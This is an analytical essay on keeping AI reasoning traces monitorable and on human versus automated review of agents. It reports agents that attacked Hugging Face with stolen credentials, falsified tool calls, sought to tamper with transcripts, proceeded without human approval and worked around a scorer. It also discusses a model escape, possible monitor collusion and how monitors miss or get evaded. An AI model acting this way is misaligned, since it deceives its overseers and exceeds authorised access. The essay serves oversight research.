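A developer can put training pressure on reasoning traces without meaning to. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its reinforcement learning graders had access to traces that should have been hidden from them. It found this when it checked past training runs with an automated system it had built to detect the problem.

SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, a Mexican news report, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. The problem did not affect GPT-5.5. One grader rewarded useful work, another penalised needless requests for confirmation, and a third penalised agents that obeyed malicious instructions planted in material they read. None was designed to detect bad thoughts. The first grader affected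 less than 0.6% of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and less than 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. The third affected less than 0.3% of the samples for the models it was used on.

OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably not made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI found no clear difference between the rewards graders gave with and without access to the trace. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

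Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders, but it is much weaker evidence against a small one. Two graders that can't see the trace may disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so a 1% effect from seeing the trace would be hard to detect.

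A small effect could still matter if it changes the traces that developers most need to see. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers the reward only for those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its traces, and hence the monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. It also thought traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, so developers would mainly lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model.

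Redwood assumes that the grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, the figure that SDP Noticias gives as an upper limit for GPT-5.4 mini. The hypothetical penalty would then affect 15 attempts in a million. Redwood gives 150 in its review, apparently because of an arithmetic error, which weakens its argument somewhat. Redwood argues that frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may exceed all the training in most published experiments on how models learn to hide things. OpenAI treats the size of its runs as a commercial secret.

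OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately gave graders access to traces. All but one exposed more samples than the accident had for any released model, and they didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident a trace sounds, but rare admissions of a bad goal might respond differently. It suggested repeating the experiments on something closer to such admissions. It also said the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report.

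### Anthropic's larger accident

Anthropic had reported a similar but larger accident a month earlier. According to its April risk report, a technical error let the code that calculates rewards see traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had affected their ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

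Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders near the end of training. The graders for Claude Opus 4 had also seen traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. Redwood also praised OpenAI in that post for seemingly keeping its traces free of such pressure, not long before OpenAI's own disclosure. Outsiders are unlikely to discover these errors unless the company reports them.

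A person could have caught the larger error with little work. Redwood suggests reading the exact input to the reward calculation for 100 random samples. If 8% of the samples contained a trace, the chance of seeing at least one would be over 99.9%. For the earlier error, that chance would be about 1%. Redwood estimates that it would have taken a few hours to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and about two weeks of one person's time to set up a fairly reliable check. The reviewer would have to know that the trace wasn't supposed to be there, since it would otherwise look like ordinary data.

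### When people act on the flags

A developer can keep the monitor out of the reward and still train against it indirectly. If people read the monitor's flags, change the training data, and retrain, repeating this until the number of flags falls, the monitor's verdicts affect the model through those people's choices.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and the monitor flags 90 of them. One change to the training data halves the cheating, and the monitor flags 45 of the remaining 50 runs. Another change leaves the cheating at 100 runs but makes the traces vaguer, so the monitor flags only 30. If a team picks the version with the fewest flags, it gets the model that cheats twice as often.

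This indirect pressure is much weaker than a direct penalty. Choosing the best of 20 versions passes at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information from the monitor to the model, while a direct penalty gives the model a verdict on every attempt. But indirect pressure builds up over many rounds and model generations, and people who write new training examples after studying flagged traces can pass on far more than 4.3 bits.

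GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. If the flagging relied partly on traces, the lower count probably overstates the improvement, because Astra is also harder to monitor. There is no evidence that OpenAI caused the drop in monitorability by selecting for fewer flags.

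How people respond to a flag matters more than whether they have read it. When Baker's team patched the bugs behind the two widespread hacks, the agent stopped cheating because the hacks no longer worked, and the patches did not reward it for writing a different trace. The blogger thezvi draws the same distinction in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, arguing that using repeated testing to find an underlying problem can work, but that patching one visible failure after another amounts to "sitting on a time bomb".

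Anthropic tries to limit the indirect pressure by separating the data it uses to find a problem from the data it uses to fix it. When its monitors or audits reveal a problem, staff build a small test that recreates it and try fixes on that test. They train on a third set of data and don't check each attempted fix against the original monitors. The company also says it has left some problems alone, including a tendency towards whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied their causes well enough. These practices should preserve much of the monitors' value, but they can't preserve all of it, because if the monitors still flag a problem after a fix, staff will presumably try another.

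After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise the model for behaviour such as giving itself more access than it should have. These tasks give no reward for finishing the work. In the time-zone example, that would remove the 10 points, so the agent would gain nothing by faking the work and hiding it.

Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes a related result from a theoretical model of audits by economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden. More frequent checks deter some violations, but they give the agents that still break the rules more reason to hide it. Random checks can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives, the agent can't predict the checks, and the penalties are large enough. Gans and Holden also consider giving an agent credit for recognising that it can't complete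 a task safely. The size of the credit matters, because if the time-zone agent earned 5 points for honestly reporting failure, its average for honest work would rise from 4 to 7, still below the 9.6 for quiet faking.

Human review has the same problem if people's verdicts on traces set the reward, because the model would learn to write traces that satisfy the reviewers. This would happen more slowly, since a person who takes five minutes over a trace can judge only 12 an hour. But developers who want more verdicts often train a model to imitate the human ones, which makes the reward depend on an automated grader again. People are more useful when they check facts outside the trace, such as what happened to the files, and use what they find to fix the task.

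### Keeping traces away from the reward

SDP Noticias reports that OpenAI's policy is not to grade traces directly when it trains models to reason. Following this policy takes some care, because the monitors OpenAI described in October 2026 read the traces of every frontier training run while other graders set the rewards. OpenAI's description of that system covers "monitoring agents without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate topic.

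After the 2026 accident, the company removed the trace from the affected reward calculations and expanded its automated detector, which searches the reward process for text from traces. A text search can catch a trace that someone has passed to a grader by mistake, but it would probably miss a summary of the trace or a monitor's score that reached the grader in the same way. Redwood's other proposed check is better at catching these because it replaces the trace, leaves everything else in the record unchanged, and tests whether the reward changes.

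Even a complete separation may not keep traces informative. Pachocki (2026), in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling its trace. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also help models reason without writing anything down. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but Pachocki concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

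Earlier evidence was more encouraging. The Decoder reported that in the March 2026 study of controllability, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut models' control over their traces by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI also found in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability overall, although monitorability did fall on some tasks that models could do with less reasoning. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the model, the tasks and the amount of training, and a developer can't assume that a run was harmless just because no grader saw the trace.

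Training on text from earlier models can also pass on the effects of an accident. A later model that learns from GPT-5.4's traces could pick up any habit of leaving things out, even if no grader ever reads the later model's own traces. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. These evaluations should reveal a broad decline early enough to change the training run, but a model that had stopped making one rare kind of admission could still get the same score.

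## What does human review add, and where does it fail?

If a model has learned to leave a motive out of its trace, a person and an automated grader will probably both miss it when they read the trace. Human review therefore has to add something besides another reading of the same text. A person may know what the agent was allowed to do, judge a case the guidelines don't settle, or recognise a failure nobody had thought to look for. People may also make different mistakes from an automated grader, and they may have the authority to stop a run. Experiments and real incidents support some of these advantages, but others rest mostly on argument.

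### How well do people check an agent's work?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to do them with. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a defect, such as a wrong result in an unusual case. The participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

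Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A developer who rechecked only the cases where reviewers felt unsure would miss most of the unfixed defects.

The participants saw code instead of reasoning traces, and they were using the agent themselves, like the user in the time-zone example who asks for a fix and then reads that every test passes. A dedicated reviewer who opens a flagged case has more reason to be suspicious, and so may do better than these results suggest.

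Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so average recall may be a poor predictor of how human reviewers would do on a new kind of case.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught more defects. But it suggests that five minutes is often too little for a careful review, which would add to the hours needed to review a monitor's flags.

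Participants spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two sets of tasks. A company that judged its reviewers by how much they clicked and typed could easily reward the less effective ones.

### Trusting the machine and losing attention

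Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence. A related problem is complacency, where people monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The passing checks in the experiment may have reassured people that nothing was wrong, much as a low score from a monitor would. But every silent defect came with passing checks, so the experiment can't show how many more defects people would have found without that reassurance.

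A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 tasks came from six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after they had seen a visible failure (39% and 40%), so the effect needs a larger test.

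Real misbehaviour is also much rarer than the defects in this experiment, where two thirds of the tasks were defective. If a monitor has 1% precision, a reviewer reads about 99 harmless cases for each real one. If one correct task is enough to make people less vigilant, 99 harmless cases could have a much larger effect, though the study didn't test such a queue. The session was also too short to provide much evidence about fatigue, and people did better in its second half.

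Older research on automation applies only partly to trace review. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", which include the problem that people who only supervise a process lose the experience they need to step in when it fails. Trace reviewers who never read ordinary traces could have a similar problem, because they would have little sense of what normal work looks like. Losing attention during a long watch is less of a concern, since a reviewer can take breaks and reread a transcript. Deference to the monitor is probably a greater concern, because anyone who opens a flagged case already knows the monitor's verdict.

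Developers can reduce this deference by hiding the monitor's score and mixing unflagged cases into the queue, so that reviewers have to reach their own verdict. They can also add planted cases and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. In the experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Even if the feedback did nothing, planted cases would let the developer estimate its reviewers' recall.

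### What happens when a person checks a monitor's flags?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, a monitor reads 10,000 traces, of which 100 are bad. It flags 90 of the bad ones and 198 harmless ones. A reviewer recognises 80% of the bad traces she reads and wrongly condemns 5% of the harmless ones. If her mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Real cases found | Harmless cases condemned | Traces she reads |
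|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 198 | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 80 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer checks the monitor's flags | 72 | 10 | 288 |
| Developer acts if either one objects | 98 | 683 | 9,712 |

Having a person check flagged cases raises precision from 31% to 88%, but it lowers recall from 90% to 72% because the reviewer dismisses 18 real cases. A reviewer who reads only flagged cases can't increase recall. The review is worthwhile if each false alarm would stop an expensive training run, but not if a missed case could be a break-in and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

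Human review raises the count from 90 to 98 cases only if the reviewer catches most of what the monitor misses. In Duzan and Stickland's study of implicit influence, the human reader found influence in only 4 of 80 sampled cases that the monitor had missed. At that rate, reading the other 9,712 traces would add about half a case to the monitor's 90. But the traces in that study often didn't contain the evidence, so the study isn't a fair test of how well a reviewer catches misses where the trace contains the evidence and the monitor misjudges it.

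The figure of 10 harmless cases is also optimistic. A harmless trace that the monitor flags will often look bad to a person too, and automation bias would make the reviewer more likely to uphold the flag. If she upheld half of the monitor's wrong flags, 99 harmless cases would remain.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed example of people and models reading traces together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other on an unsanctioned message board.

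The three investigators couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Even at two million tokens each, or roughly 1.5 million words, one transcript would take about 100 hours to read, and all of them would take 65 years of full-time work. Reading 12 hours a day, the investigators could have finished about two transcripts between them in the time they had.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. For each stretch of text, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on Sol then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, returned to the transcripts for more detail, and wrote up the findings. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and selected parts of many transcripts,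 and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. METR estimates that the model analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

Using Sol made the investigation possible, but the investigators had to trust it more than they wanted to. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, and the passages it selected made little sense without a lot of context. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another time, it made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

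Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it read about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account didn't make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

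The human investigators recognised the deception that both Sol agents had played down. This is good evidence that people can notice when a monitor is too lenient, but it is a single case, and the investigators may have missed others like it. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but nobody tested this, and the investigators didn't have enough time.

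GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### What the reading showed about motive

Each task required the agents to break into test software through a specific vulnerability and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents soon worked out how to generate the strings without breaking in. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained another way. They attacked Hugging Face partly to look for information on how the scorer worked.

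METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer, and less about stealing answers. The actions alone would have fitted either explanation, but the reasoning traces helped distinguish between them.

The numbers behind this conclusion are less reliable. Sol tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

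Reading selected passages is much better for confirming that something happened than for measuring how often it happened. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which establishes that at least one agent knew the attack went beyond its instructions. The investigators had to rely on Sol's searches to estimate how many agents knew, or to look for a more serious plan that nobody had yet found. These searches found little reasoning about hiding from people, but METR says they can't rule out stronger examples.

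The investigators were also limited in what they could learn. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could redact the report and allowed only 30 raw quotations from the reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

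### Noticing that the record is incomplete

The investigators' most useful contribution may have been to check whether the data was complete. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took 100 random messages from the message board and had a model trace them to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the model could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

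OpenAI then provided a much more complete set of transcripts. When the investigators repeated the test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent whose transcript they had. A model did most of the tracing both times, but people decided to check for missing transcripts and persuaded OpenAI to supply them. A grader that reads only the transcripts it receives won't find missing ones unless someone asks it to check.

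The investigation's follow-up analysis also found that some agents had falsified their tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A transcript would show one command while the computer ran another, or show output that the command never produced. The investigators then added a search for this, which found at least 96 affected transcripts but missed falsified calls by the agent that had started the message board.

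The falsified calls that were found were small, obvious tests, but they are a problem for human review too. A reviewer who checks a trace against the recorded actions assumes the record is accurate. If agents can alter the record, the reviewer needs evidence from a system the agents don't control, such as network logs.

People misread the transcripts as well. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, when it was part of an agent's name. They never worked out what some other phrases meant. The agents wrote in English, but they used so much shorthand that a person without the surrounding messages could easily misunderstand them.

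### Knowing what the agent was allowed to do

People inside a company often know things that a transcript leaves out. For example, the agents wrote at length about a strict scorer, but the investigators understood from OpenAI that the check the agents feared had never been run. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, which might help explain why they followed requests from the message board. Testing that explanation was outside the agreed scope of the investigation.

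This is evidence that outside knowledge helps a reviewer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has to be human. A developer can put the same information in a grader's prompt, which worked very well in Xu's study of leaked customer data. Human reviewers still have an advantage when permissions exist only in someone's memory or in a conversation the grader can't see. A contractor who reviews flags without access to the team that set the task may know no more than the grader.

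How to judge ambiguous cases is harder to specify in advance. METR found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. People are responsible for choosing the definition that fits the question, but they don't necessarily apply it accurately or consistently, and human labellers often disagree on broad categories.

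### Can models find unforeseen failures?

An OpenAI method described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) challenges the assumption that people are better than models at noticing problems nobody put on a list. Models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, judge whether the assistant caused it, and group the problems they find to reveal common patterns.

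In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user came back annoyed that the data was gone, which alerted the judge to the mistake. In another conversation, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer was harmless by itself, so a search for individual bad replies could have missed the pattern.

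Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. This helps a developer decide where to look, but the judge still has to identify the violations. If violations occur in 1% of ordinary conversations and 2% of those where the mood gets worse, 98% of the second group contain no violation. If that group makes up only 5% of all conversations, it includes less than a tenth of the violations.

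The method shows that models can recognise failures without a list, which weakens the case for giving this job only to people. But it still depends heavily on people, because it starts from users' reactions. Sheahan also uses human experts' labels to test how accurately the judges rate a problem's severity, and GPT-5 matched those labels better than the older models o3 and o1. The judges read conversations, not reasoning traces, and users can't react to something they never notice. If the time-zone agent fakes a test and the user happily accepts the result, nothing in the user's reaction would lead the method to select the conversation.

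OpenAI reports that its coding monitor flagged everything employees had reported, and more. This is also weaker evidence against human review than it sounds, because those employees came across problems while doing other work and, judging by the coding experiment, may have missed many. The comparison doesn't show what trained reviewers would have found, but it does suggest that waiting for employees to complain is a poor substitute for monitoring.

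### Why privacy limits human reading

A trace can contain medical details, private messages, passwords or a customer's source code. Employees see less of this if a model reads the traces first and passes on only the ones it flags. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 10,000 of 10 million harmless conversations for employees to read. Having a model read the conversations still raises questions about how the company uses the data.

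Flagging can also direct employees to especially sensitive conversations. Sheahan's method looks for users who are becoming upset, and they may have been discussing something they would least want a stranger to read. It used only conversations from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and the published examples paraphrase users instead of quoting them.

Checking for what the monitor missed conflicts with privacy, because reviewers have to read a sample of mostly harmless conversations. An audit of 3,000 would expose thousands of people's conversations that had shown no sign of a problem. A developer could sample only users who consent, but their conversations may differ from other users', so the estimate of what the monitor missed might not apply to everyone. Removing names and passwords first would help, as long as it didn't also remove the evidence.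 Internal coding traffic is easier to audit because the company can set clear rules for its own employees.

### The authority to stop a run

Someone who confirms a problem also needs the power to act on it. When a model escaped in September 2026, OpenAI's staff could respond while the training run was still going. The three investigators of the July attack could read much more, but they arrived more than two weeks after it ended.

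Some alerts already pause an agent's work automatically, so stopping an agent doesn't always require a person. The argument for keeping people in charge of larger decisions is mostly about responsibility. Pausing a frontier training run affects many other people's work, and someone has to weigh those effects and answer for the decision. No experiment here shows that people make this decision better than a model would.

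Developers shouldn't count on agents to bring problems to a person. METR searched for cases where an agent considered alerting people to the cheating or the attack and found between three and six, but none of the agents did so. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the plan as social engineering. In another case, an agent announced a high-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Human approval could fail the same way if a system treats silence as permission, especially at night. For dangerous actions, the agent should have to wait until someone approves.

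## Can further automated checks take the human reviewer's place?

Making an agent wait for a person's approval is safe but slow, so a developer can require it for only a few actions. For the rest, developers usually add another automated check instead. Whether that is good enough depends on what the new check can detect that the first monitor couldn't, and on what the developer will use the result to decide.

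### The case for leaving it to models

OpenAI comes closest to arguing that further automated checks can take the human reviewer's place. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It reasons that safeguards run by models will get stronger as the models do.

The clearest advantage of automated checks over human reviewers is speed. In the September escape, a person began reviewing the alert about 18 minutes after the breach, which is fast for a person. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 108 actions in 18 minutes. An automated check can judge each action before the agent carries it out.

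Models can also read far more than people for the same money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If a developer spends $10 million on computing for 10 million trajectories, monitoring would cost about $2 million more. At $100 an hour, $2 million would pay for 20,000 hours of human reading, enough for 120,000 trajectories at ten minutes each, or 1.2% of the total.

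A developer can also run the same grader, with the same prompt, on last year's traces and this year's, so any change in the flag rate isn't due to new staff or a tired reviewer. When a better model comes out, the developer can switch all the grading to it at once. OpenAI says its reasoning models can already detect misbehaviour from subtle reactions by users who don't realise anything is wrong.

Human review is also weaker than it sounds. The reviewers in the coding experiment fixed only 39% of the silent defects. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that companies will remove the person "once the human is not contributing to the loop". He is warning about competitive pressure, which could lead companies to remove people before the evidence supports it.

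### The case for keeping people

Few people want humans to read everything, but those who want to keep human reviewers argue that a set of models can't establish its own reliability. Korbak and colleagues, who support chain-of-thought monitoring, write that monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety" where a task doesn't require thinking out loud. METR's investigators also found serious mistakes in GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the July transcripts.

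Testing models only against each other doesn't reveal the blind spots they share. Suppose 100 traces contain misbehaviour, and a developer tests a monitor against another model's verdicts. The other model recognises 80 of the bad traces. The monitor recognises 76 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Its measured recall is 76 out of 80, or 95%, but its true recall is 76%. A third model with the same blind spot would confirm the wrong figure. Human labels could correct it if people recognise some of the 20 missed traces. Known outcomes could also correct it, such as an agent passing a test that it couldn't have passed honestly.

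An automated monitor also can't be held accountable for a missed case, either by an employer or by a regulator, and if every layer is a model, each team can blame another team's layer. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for the monitor, its threshold and its known gaps. It is a weaker reason to have a person read the flags, because a reviewer who approves hundreds of verdicts a day can be blamed for a mistake they had little chance to prevent.

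### Would a model report its own kind?

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which one of its newest models watched agents that also ran on the company's models. A reader asked Marcus Williams, who worked on the system at OpenAI, why a model that had started scheming would report itself.

Williams agreed that this was a concern, and said OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He still thought the most powerful models should do most of the monitoring, partly because the main misalignment OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. But he said OpenAI checked every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

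This is a reasonable answer for the behaviour he described, since an agent desperate to pass a test has no obvious reason to cover for another agent. It is less reassuring about scheming, because OpenAI's evidence that its agents weren't scheming came partly from these monitors, and monitors that were covering for the agents would have produced the same evidence.

Another participant pointed out that small models are often distilled from larger ones, meaning they are trained to imitate them, and might inherit their misalignment. A small model used as a second monitor may therefore be less independent than it looks. Asked about attacks designed to evade detection, Williams replied that red-teaming the monitor was a high priority, and that a monitor should notice a model planning such an attack because models seemed to have little control over their traces. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's reported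 controllability was 60.9%, which makes that argument much weaker.

### How much does a second monitor add?

Suppose two monitors each miss a share *p* of the bad cases, and the developer escalates a case if either one flags it. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that would happen by luck. The second is the additional overlap from errors the monitors share. If each monitor misses 10% and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%:

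0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

Out of 100 bad cases, the second monitor catches nine that the first missed if their errors are independent, but only four or five if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the experiments on frontier judges, the correlations were about 0.5, even between models from different companies.

An older or weaker model can be as useful as a second strong one if it makes different mistakes. When the monitors have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

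both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the strong monitor misses 10%, the weak one misses 40%, and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1. Both then miss about 5.5% (0.04 + 0.015), the same as for two strong monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. This supports Williams' use of older models, provided that their errors are different. However, the weak monitor will probably raise more false alarms, which a person or another system has to deal with.

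Even a second strong monitor adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million harmless trajectories, and the false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, the total rises from about 10,000 to about 15,000. The developer could instead escalate only the cases that both monitors flag, which would cut false alarms to about 5,000 but lower recall from 90% to 85.5%.

Adding more monitors eventually stops helping if some traces don't contain the evidence. Suppose 5 of every 100 bad traces show no sign of the misbehaviour. Every monitor misses those 5, and each independently misses 5 of the other 95. Each monitor then misses 10% of the bad traces, and two monitors both miss about 5.3%, close to what we would see if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. A third monitor lowers this to just above 5%, and no number of extra monitors can lower it further than 5%.

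To know how much a second monitor helps, the developer also has to measure how correlated the two monitors' misses are, which requires a large set of cases with trustworthy labels. In a test with only 100 bad cases, two monitors that each miss 10% might share five or six misses, and a couple more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. Combining monitors can reduce the number of people reading live traffic, but it still depends on people to label the test set.

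### Evidence from outside the trace

A model that investigates flags can find new evidence if it goes beyond the transcript, for example by rerunning the tests. If it only reads the agent's account, it gives a second opinion on the same text, which can make matters worse, as happened when one Sol agent reviewed another's account in the July investigation.

People can check an investigating model by reading a random sample of the flags it dismisses, which is far more efficient than sampling unflagged traffic. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 10,090 of 10 million trajectories, including 90 of the 100 real cases. If the investigating model dismisses 9,900 of those flags, and 18 of them are real, an auditor would find about one real case for every 550 dismissals, or every 92 hours at ten minutes each. The unflagged traffic contains about one real case per million trajectories. This audit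 measures how well the investigating model works, but it gives no information about the ten cases the monitor missed.

Activation probes don't depend on what the agent writes, so they might detect a motive that the trace leaves out. But developers generally build probes from labelled examples, so errors in the labels can carry over to the probe. In a layered system like OpenAI's, models that read transcripts also review the probes' flags. If a probe correctly detects something that neither the trace nor the actions reveal, these models may well dismiss it as a false alarm.

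Korbak and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of evidence by checking whether methods that examine the model's internals also identify the words a monitor treats as important. Agreement is a reason to trust both. When the two disagree, researchers usually need an experiment or a case with a known answer to find out which is wrong.

System logs are the best substitute for a human reader on questions of fact. If a network log shows a connection to an outside server, the connection happened, however innocent the agent's explanation sounds. The security engineers who maintain the logs have to check that the logs cover the right systems and that agents can't change them. For example, a network log wouldn't help with the faked time-zone test, because the agent only edited a local file.

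The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as storage that allows each record to be written only once. This prevents later edits, but if an agent falsifies a tool call before the system saves it, write-once storage will preserve the falsified version. Even an accurate record won't settle why an agent did something.

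Another company can also do the checking. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to produce thousands of simulated interactions with OpenAI's models, some as long as a novella. It assessed them using summaries written by Claude and its own manual review. An outside company has less reason to overlook a rival's problems, and its models may miss different things than the rival's models do. But the exercise doesn't show that one company's model could take over the review of another's live traffic, because the interactions were simulated and people at Anthropic still read some of the material.

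### Which decisions can go without a person?

On present evidence, developers can let automated checks block individual actions, at least where a false alarm only makes the agent try again. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and a check wrongly blocks 1% of them, the agent has to retry two. Waiting for a person to approve all 200 would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

A determined agent can also retry a harmful action. If a check misses 10% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten versions has about a 65% chance of getting one through. The system therefore needs to count how often it blocks an agent and stop one that keeps trying. A person should be told about such an agent even if every block worked, because its persistence may be more important than any single attempt.

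A developer can also automate a temporary pause. Suppose a needless pause costs $50,000 and failing to pause during a real break-in costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.5%, even if more than 99% of alerts are false. These figures are invented, and a developer whose run stopped ten times a day would soon raise the threshold, but they show why a pause needs less proof than an accusation.

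OpenAI's procedure in August followed this logic but relied on people to act. For the highest-priority alerts, OpenAI expected responders to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag was false. By October it was building an automatic version of this rule.

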